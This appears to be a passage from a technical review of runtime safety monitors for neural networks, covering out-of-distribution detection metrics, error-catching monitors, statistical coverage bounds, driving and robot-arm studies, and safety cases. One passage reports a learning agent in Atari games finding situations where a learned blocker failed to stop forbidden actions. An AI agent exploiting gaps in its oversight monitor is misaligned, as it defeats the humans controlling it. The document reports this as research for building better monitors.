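The softmax baseline compares well with other methods on these benchmarks, but it misses most unfamiliar pictures at a typical threshold. Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 of over 60% on 14 ImageNet models, which means that a monitor based on the main network's outputs catches, on average, fewer than 40% of unfamiliar pictures if it flags 5% of familiar ones.

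The scores separated new classes from the ambiguous familiar pictures, to which several labels apply, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They did about as well as chance on close-up pictures of striped textures, because the networks were as confident on these as on familiar pictures.

Some researchers instead measure how much several networks trained on the same data disagree, expecting more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that adding training data makes the networks agree on everything, including unfamiliar inputs. They tested this by approximately averaging over many possible final layers of a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

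They found similar problems in text. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. On unfamiliar pairs from two other collections, its confidence scores had an FPR@95 above 95% for the first, SNLI, and above 92% for the second. A random score would have an FPR@95 of 95%. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the familiar data, so the model may have judged many SNLI pairs correctly. The test counts every accepted unfamiliar pair as a failure of the monitor, even if the model's answer was right.

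### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong way to judge a safety monitor. They define the scope of a main network f as the inputs it answers correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. An ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, whether or not they resemble the training data. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection.

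Their argument has three parts:

- **The purpose of a safety monitor is to stop wrong answers.** Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a substitute for this goal, and it rests on the belief that a network is right on familiar inputs and wrong on others.
- **The substitute is ambiguous.** When they brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in three steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step is an obvious place for "unfamiliar" to begin, and a monitor that flagged every picture at the second step would reject more right answers than wrong ones.
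- **The substitute is unnecessary in tests.** Benchmark pictures have labels, so a researcher can simply count the main network's errors.

To find out how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels for "familiar" and "unfamiliar". They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three with pictures altered to fool the network. They tested each pair on two types of network, for a total of 54 tests.

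When the unfamiliar pictures came from new classes, so that every answer to them was wrong, the perfect detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share in the tests with distorted or deliberately altered pictures, where it also rejected many right answers.

The exact percentage depends on the mixture of test pictures. If a test contains F familiar pictures, U pictures of new classes and a main network with an error rate of e on familiar pictures, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of the errors:

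U / (U + eF)

With 10,000 pictures of each kind, the share is 95% at an error rate of 5% and 80% at an error rate of 25%. The share also falls if unfamiliar pictures are less common than familiar ones, as they usually are in practice.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the rankings differed between the two kinds of test. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, flags a picture if its features fall outside the ranges recorded in training, much like the score of Yahiaoui and colleagues. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out as much at catching unfamiliar pictures.

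The aim of catching errors also changes how a developer should build such a monitor. One of the networks Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, which often had unusual features that widened the recorded ranges. When the researchers built the monitor without misclassified pictures, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

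Later work on safety monitors has adopted this approach. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers aircraft landing, widens the scope to inputs on which the main network is "acceptably accurate".

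Evaluators who count errors still need to choose test inputs, because a monitor may catch most errors caused by fog but few caused by new objects. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first identify the threats likely to occur in their application and then test the monitor on each one.

### Joint scoring of wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that has to catch both kinds of trouble may need two scores. As described earlier, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes accepting an answer only if it passes one threshold for familiarity and another for likely correctness. Li, Sha and colleagues measure the result with a version of the F1 score:

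precision = correct accepted answers / all accepted answers

recall = correct accepted answers / all familiar inputs

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example with ten familiar pictures and two airplanes, the system accepts seven correct answers and one airplane, so its precision is 7/8, its recall is 7/10 and its F1 is 0.78. The new measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach. A companion measure, DS-AURC, is the lowest selective risk that any pair can reach at each level of coverage, averaged over all levels.

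The table gives this average risk on OpenOOD's test sets, with accepted unfamiliar pictures counted as errors. Gram scores a picture by how unusual the correlations between its features are. The near and far columns are not directly comparable because the risk also depends on how many unfamiliar pictures each test contains.

| | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
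| Softmax alone | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Gram alone | 53.6% | 54.9% | 48.8% | 42.5% |
| Softmax and Gram | 20.1% | 31.3% | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Softmax and nearest neighbours | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |

Adding a second score reduced the risk noticeably on far pictures but only slightly on near ones. Gram was a poor score by itself, but of the scores tested, it was the most useful addition to softmax on far pictures from CIFAR-100.

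Two scores can never do worse than one by these measures, because the thresholds can always be set to ignore the second score. The measures also use the thresholds that work best on the test results, which a developer cannot know in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then applied them to a test in which the unfamiliar pictures were handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which limits unusually high activations before computing a score. The table gives F1.

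| | Softmax alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 | 0.244 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| Best thresholds for the test | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.319 |

Using both scores still worked best, but it beat the better single score by only 0.011. Choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar picture reduced performance by 0.059.

A joint measure can also change which main network looks best. CutMix, which trains a network on pictures pasted together from parts of others, slightly improved a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy and its detection of handwritten digits. But it made the network's confidence a worse guide to errors on familiar pictures, and ordinary training scored better on the joint measures.

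Improving the main network again helped at least as much as adding a second score. SURE+, a training method from the same paper, combines data augmentation with averaging the network's weights over time. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, the network trained this way had an average risk of 17.3% on near pictures and 31.4% on far ones. The ordinary network with the best second score had average risks of 19.6% and 31.3%.

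### Tuning a monitor to one kind of outlier

In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that adjusts a monitor's settings for a chosen kind of unfamiliar input and then tests it on other kinds. They used it on 19 monitors for a small network that reads handwritten digits, first without tuning. One monitor, GradNorm, had an AUROC of 0.89 for digits with added noise but 0 for digits with inverted colours, which means it rated every inverted digit as more familiar than every ordinary one. Reversing the score would fix this but lower the AUROC for noisy digits to 0.11.

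Even the hardware can affect the results. A monitor based on the distance between features detected inverted digits with an AUROC of 1.00 on a graphics processor but 0.12 on an ordinary processor. The two processors' numbers differed by at most about one millionth, but a standard function that measures how features vary together greatly magnified the difference.

Azeem and colleagues then tuned four monitors to catch photographs from CIFAR-10 while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The table gives the share of photographs each monitor flagged.

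| | Energy | Box | ODIN | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (false alarms) | 3% | 9% | 17% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 17% | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Japanese characters | 31% | 1% | 15% | 91% |
| Digits with random noise | 8% | 9% | 19% | 29% |

The Gaussian monitor, which models each neuron's usual activations with a bell curve, caught nearly all the photographs. It flagged noisy digits no more often than ordinary ones, so it could not detect the noise at this setting. It flagged only 20% of blurred digits, a lower rate than for ordinary digits. The box monitor and ODIN, a score based on softmax, flagged photographs less often than ordinary digits, even though the goal was to catch photographs.

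The comparison is not entirely fair, because the tool searched for settings at random and the monitors raised very different numbers of false alarms. The energy monitor, which computes its score from the logits, raised only a tenth of the false alarms it was allowed. When Azeem and colleagues instead tuned the monitors to catch Japanese characters, and searched more systematically for the settings of two of them, the energy monitor beat the Gaussian one on noisy, blurred and rotated digits. A developer who compares monitors therefore has to specify both the inputs used for tuning and those used for testing.

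### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain thousands of unfamiliar pictures, but a system in use may receive very few. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 95 unfamiliar inputs and 4,995 familiar ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
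| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or 1.9%. In a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. If π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, t the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of familiar inputs that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

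For half of its alarms to be right in this example, the monitor could flag only 95 familiar inputs, or about 0.1% of them. AUROC is a poor guide to whether a monitor can keep false alarms this low, because it averages over all thresholds. A monitor with the 60% FPR@95 that Li and colleagues measured would do worse than the one in the table. At the same false alarm rate, it would catch 40 unfamiliar inputs, and 0.8% of its alarms would be right.

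Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. The monitor in the table still reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs that get through from 100 to 5. Its 5,090 alarms may be acceptable if each one only saves a picture for later review, but probably not if each one stops a vehicle.

Some alarms on familiar inputs are also useful if the aim is to catch wrong answers. Suppose the main network is wrong on 999 familiar inputs (1%) and all 100 unfamiliar ones. If the monitor flags familiar inputs regardless of whether the answer is right, about 50 of its 4,995 false alarms will be on wrong answers. A perfect OOD detector would raise no false alarms but would catch only 100 of the 1,099 wrong answers, or about 9%.

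## How much of a main network's failures is covered

A developer who says that monitors and specialists cover 95% of a main network's failures is claiming both that these auxiliary networks flag or correct nearly all failures of the kinds already seen and that failures of new kinds will be rare. Each claim needs its own evidence, because catching known failures doesn't show how often new kinds will occur.

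### Bounding the miss rate

Suppose a monitor catches all n of the main network's failures in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all n failures in a test, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, a monitor that catches 300 failures out of 300 probably misses fewer than 1%. If it misses one of the n failures, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it misses two, to about 6.3/n.

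Here n is the number of failures, not the number of inputs, so it takes more labelled inputs to show that a monitor covers the failures of a more accurate main network. To find 300 failures, the developer needs about 6,000 labelled inputs if the main network is wrong on 5% of them, and about 300,000 if it is wrong on 0.1%.

The bound also requires independent trials. Suppose a test contains 3,000 failures, all video frames from ten foggy drives, and the monitor catches either every frame of a drive or none. The test then amounts to ten trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 26%.

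The failures must also come from the conditions in which the system will work, and the developer must choose the monitor and its threshold before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 monitors on 300 failures each, and each monitor has a true miss rate of 1%. If the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one monitor misses none. Reporting only that monitor's result would make its miss rate look lower than it is.

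### Failures of kinds not yet seen

The Good–Turing estimate uses a log of past failures to predict how many future ones will be of a new kind. If the log contains N failures and N₁ of the kinds in it have occurred exactly once, then:

share of further failures that are of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

If a log holds 200 failures and 12 kinds appear only once, the estimated probability that the next failure is of a new kind is 6%. A failure picked at random from the log has a 12/200 chance of being the only one of its kind, and therefore of a kind missing from the other 199. The next failure relates to the 200 already logged in almost the same way.

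Failures of known kinds make up an expected 94% of all failures. If the auxiliary networks handle 99% of these and none of the new kinds, the expected coverage is 0.94 × 0.99, or about 93%. Coverage may be higher, because a monitor can catch a failure that nobody anticipated.

The estimate depends on how the developer sorts failures into kinds. If "fog" is one kind, 30 failures in fog add nothing to N₁. If the developer divides them by time of day and type of road, several may become the only example of their kind, which would raise the estimate. The estimate is 100% if every failure is its own kind and 0% if they are all the same kind. A useful division groups failures that the same monitor or specialist would handle.

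If people find failures only by reviewing alarms, the log omits the failures that the monitors miss. A developer can avoid this by also checking a random sample of accepted answers. Good–Turing also assumes that future failures come from the same mixture as past ones, so if every logged failure happened in summer, the estimate is a poor guide to a car's first winter.

### Guarantees for selective prediction

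Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure bounds the selective risk instead of the miss rate. It searches for a confidence threshold using m labelled inputs that the main network did not train on. At each threshold it tries, it counts the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, k, and finds the error rate b that satisfies:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ′

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. When k is zero, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ′, which gives the 3/n rule if δ′ is 0.05.

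The search halves the range of possible thresholds at each step, so it needs about log₂ m steps. To keep the overall chance of a false guarantee below δ, it divides δ equally among the steps, and each step's share is δ′. With 2,500 inputs and δ = 0.05, there are 12 steps, and δ′ is about 0.004. If a threshold accepts 2,000 inputs with 10 errors, the observed risk is 0.5% and the guaranteed upper limit on the risk is about 1.1%.

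This limit also implies a minimum failure coverage. If the main network is wrong on 5% of all inputs and the system answers 80%, the equation relating the measures gives a failure coverage of at least 1 − (0.011 × 0.8) / 0.05, or about 82%.

As noted earlier, the guarantee lapses when the input distribution changes. Suppose 5% of inputs now belong to new classes, and the monitor accepts 40% of those. It still accepts 80% of the familiar inputs, with an error rate of 0.5%. The selective risk is now:

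(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1%

This is almost three times the guaranteed limit, although neither network has changed. The developer could rerun the procedure on labelled inputs from the new distribution, but would first have to notice that the distribution had changed.

Better-calibrated probabilities are not enough to improve the trade-off between risk and coverage. If a correction lowers confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.7, they are closer to the true chances of being right, but their order is the same, so the system still rejects the same inputs first. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists ranking errors among five sources of the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect one, and explains that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

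### SelfOracle in a driving simulator

With these statistical tools, a failure counts as caught if the monitor flags it. In a moving vehicle, the alarm must also come early enough to act on. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) tested this with SelfOracle, an autoencoder that monitors images from a car's front camera.

Several versions of SelfOracle were trained on images from normal driving, and a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, was fitted to each version's reconstruction errors. The threshold is set so that, under this curve, an error exceeds it with a chosen probability ε. In one example, the average error was about 0.038, and the threshold for ε = 0.01 works out to about 0.065. SelfOracle averages the errors of recent frames so that one odd image does not set off an alarm.

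The team ran three driving networks on three simulated tracks, in normal conditions and with changes in daylight, rain, snow and fog. The tests produced 526 scored failures, in which the car hit something or left the road. An alarm counted as a catch only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

The table compares two versions of SelfOracle with DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures how far an image's features are from those of normal images. The last column is for the altered conditions.

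| | Failures flagged in time | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions | Alarms followed by a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, ε = 0.05 | 77% | 12% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Variational autoencoder, ε = 0.01 | 56% | 5% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Sequence predictor, ε = 0.05 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 31% |
| DeepRoad, ε = 0.05 | 33% | 10% | 5.4% | 12% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the detailed results give 4.6%. Each rate is a share of windows about three seconds long, so 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute. The stricter setting would produce one about every 25 minutes.

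AUROC alone is not enough to choose a monitor. The sequence predictor, which predicts each frame from earlier ones, had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the variational autoencoder's 0.924. Yet it flagged only 10% of failures because its threshold, set from a fitted curve, was too high.

The long warning time may be partly due to the simulator, where rain, fog and darkness built up and faded over a minute, so the images often looked unusual well before the car failed. Stocco and colleagues give this as a possible reason why predictions were still fairly good six seconds ahead. There would be no such warning before a sudden hazard, such as a child running into the road. The researchers also scored the alarms on recordings, without a backup system taking control, so the 77% is the share of failures flagged in time, not the share prevented.

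Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the same simulator in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification*. They found that disagreement within a group of driving networks predicted most failures without false alarms, outperforming an autoencoder monitor. A separate autoencoder may therefore not be the best choice even for the kind of test on which SelfOracle did well.

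### A network that replaces a human overseer

A monitor can also act on each decision before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person spent about four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari games and blocking catastrophic actions. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. A network called the blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and then replaced the person.

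The blocker prevented every catastrophe of a simple kind but only reduced the number of more complex ones, and the agent found situations in which the blocker failed. The 3/n rule assumes a constant miss rate, but the blocker's may rise after the test, because an agent that keeps learning can return to any situation in which a forbidden action got through and earned points. Saunders and colleagues also concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments.

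### Dropped boxes and late alarms

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, compared a monitor's detection score with the number of accidents it could help prevent. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the scene in five ways and counted dangerous drops, in which the box fell to the floor or more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

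For each drop, they replayed the attempt repeatedly, stopping the arm one step earlier each time, until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as in time only if it came before the last step at which stopping the arm still prevented the drop. The table shows the results for the monitor that did best on this measure out of three. This monitor is a network that predicts the next state of the scene and raises an alarm when its prediction is far off.

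| Change | AUROC for detecting the change | Dangerous drops in 100 attempts | Drops that stopping could prevent | Drops flagged in time | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

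The monitor detected the moving box almost perfectly but flagged only 29% of the drops in time. Most of this shortfall came from the fallback, because stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops. Even a perfect monitor would have scored only 40%. With the heavier box, stopping could have prevented all 30 drops, so the shortfall came from the monitor. A heavier box may behave normally until the arm tries to lift it.

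The three monitors had average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90 for detecting the changes. They flagged between 52% and 65% of the drops early enough, with false alarm rates of 81% to 85%. The AUROCs measure how well a monitor detects that the scene has changed, but the arm often succeeded despite the change, including in 82 of 100 attempts with the heavier box.

Repeated checks may also have added false alarms. Haider and colleagues set each threshold to accept 99% of steps in normal operation. Over 50 independent steps, such a monitor has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A developer who wants at most one false alarm in 100 attempts of that length would have to set the threshold to accept about 99.98% of normal steps.

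### Three monitors for aircraft landing

Using several monitors can catch more of the main network's failures, but the answers left after the extra rejections may be only slightly more reliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three monitors, none of them a neural network, on a network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. Another checks the image's brightness, saturation and two other simple properties. The third compares the main network's internal features with those recorded for correct detections.

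The main network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The measures below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers that each monitor rejected.

| | Images rejected | Failure coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
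| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors on average. The error rate was 17.7% among accepted images, only slightly below the 20.2% among all images. The checks on position and image properties did barely better than random rejection. Overlap between the monitors was not the main problem, because the share of errors they caught together was close to the 51% expected if they caught errors independently of one another.

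Distorting the images changed the results. With medium blur, the image-property monitor rejected every image, although the main network was still right on 58% of them. With heavy noise, the main network was wrong on 82% of images, and the feature monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong answers but 46% of the right ones, which is much worse than rejecting at random. The feature monitor uses the main network's own features as input, so noise that causes errors in the network could also cause errors in the monitor.

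The paper concludes that these monitors still reject too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems. The tests used single images, so they do not show how much warning a pilot would get during an approach.

### Uneven coverage between groups

A monitor that covers most failures overall can still cover few of those that affect a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* examines this problem on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In one, a network has to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

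The network can be confident when it makes errors of this kind. The paper analyses them using the margin, which is the network's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the system answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between.

Suppose the margins of a majority group and a minority group are normally distributed with means of 1 and −0.25, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The minority makes up 10% of inputs. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold from 0 to 1.

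| | Accuracy, no rejection | Accuracy, τ = 1 | Failure coverage, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 96% | 86% |
| Minority | 40% | 32% | 62% |
| Everyone | 80% | 91% | 79% |

Rejecting uncertain inputs raises overall accuracy by 11 points but makes the answers for the minority less accurate. The paper proves that, for symmetric distributions like these, increasing the threshold raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for a group that starts below. The proof requires a condition on the curve's shape that the normal distribution meets.

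When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the system rejected more inputs. On pairs of sentences, rejection helped every group, but unequally. When the system answered only half the inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. These tests used the main network's own confidence to decide what to reject, and averaging over networks with randomly disabled units gave similar results. They did not include a separately trained error predictor.

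Training the main network to minimise the loss of its worst-off group greatly reduced the problem. Accuracy was then more equal across groups before any inputs were rejected, and rejecting inputs improved it for the worst-off group as well as on average. The method requires group labels during training, which aren't always available. To check for the problem in a finished system, a developer must also bound the miss rate within each group, because catching all 300 failures in a test is weak evidence about a group that supplied only 10 of them.

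A system's owner could also make coverage uneven on purpose. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that someone can manipulate a network's uncertainty to deny service while keeping the network accurate. The proposed defence combines audits of the network's calibration with cryptographic proof that the owner is running the audited network.

### What a safety case requires

Engineers usually present the evidence for an autonomous system's safety in a safety case, a structured argument backed by documents. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how a monitor fits into one. The engineers first specify the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. They then work out how each learned component could contribute to an accident and set safety requirements for it. People independent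 of the developers test the component against these requirements on data kept out of training.

The domain also helps classify failures. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a traffic-sign detector built for Europe might be shown a Chinese sign, which is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of how it was trained, even with enough examples. A monitor that checks the car's location could rule out Chinese signs but would not help with the other two problems.

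Specifying the domain and keeping to it can be difficult. In the landing study, only 64% of the images supplied for training met the researchers' definition of the domain, even though they checked only the aircraft's position and angle.

Aviation and road-safety bodies have begun to set expectations for such systems. The landing study cites guidance in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency stresses the need to detect unfamiliar inputs. Haider and colleagues describe ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard under which developers are expected to deal with dangerous conditions they did not foresee and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They note that the standard is vague about acceptance criteria for particular machine-learning methods.

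They propose that a safety argument for a monitor should answer three questions:

- Do the developers understand how unfamiliar situations could arise in this domain?
- Is there good evidence that the monitor detects them?
- Do the monitor and its fallback together reduce the rate of accidents?

AUROC on a benchmark is evidence only for the second question. The replayed drops are also evidence for the third, because replaying them tests whether stopping the arm would have helped.

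Some engineers hope to avoid certifying the main network by certifying only the system that takes over from it. Haider and colleagues describe one such proposal but note that it leaves the design of the monitor that triggers the takeover for later work. The certified fallback does nothing unless the monitor raises an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors are kept simple to make them highly reliable. For example, a factory robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with a laser's distance reading. An auxiliary neural network is much harder to verify, so its developers have to rely more on statistical evidence.

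That evidence also has to stay current. Hodge and colleagues say that engineers must maintain the safety case throughout the system's life, record any violations of its requirements, and plan how to respond to alerts. The plan should cover the immediate action and how the engineers will assess and fix the cause.

### Alarms and fallbacks

An alarm prevents an accident only if it comes in time and the fallback works:

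share of failures prevented = share flagged in time × share of those that the fallback prevents

A monitor can prevent failures only when paired with a working fallback. If the monitor flags 77% of failures in time and the fallback prevents 90% of those, the system prevents about 69% of all failures.

The fallback can also cause accidents, for example by stopping a car on a motorway. Suppose a car's driving network would cause one accident per 100 hours, and every alarm triggers an emergency stop. At SelfOracle's looser setting, 100 hours of normal driving would bring about 5,500 false alarms. The stops would prevent an average of 0.69 accidents, so the system reduces accidents only if fewer than about one in 8,000 false stops causes an accident. The stricter setting flags only 56% of failures, but it raises only about 240 false alarms, so it reduces accidents if fewer than about one in 480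 false stops causes an accident. With this fallback, the stricter setting could easily make the car safer than the looser one, even though it catches fewer failures.

A gentler response, such as slowing down, makes false alarms less dangerous but may prevent fewer accidents. A more specific monitor can also help, as in Ferreira and colleagues' example of a braking system that stops for pedestrians but only slows slightly for other vehicles. This makes the car more useful than one that stops for every object, but the system relies on a neural network to tell pedestrians from vehicles.

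When the fallback is a person, false alarms can also teach them to ignore real alerts, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. If an operator responds to only half of the alarms that come in time, the 69% in the example falls to about 35%, although the monitor's measured failure coverage stays at 77%.
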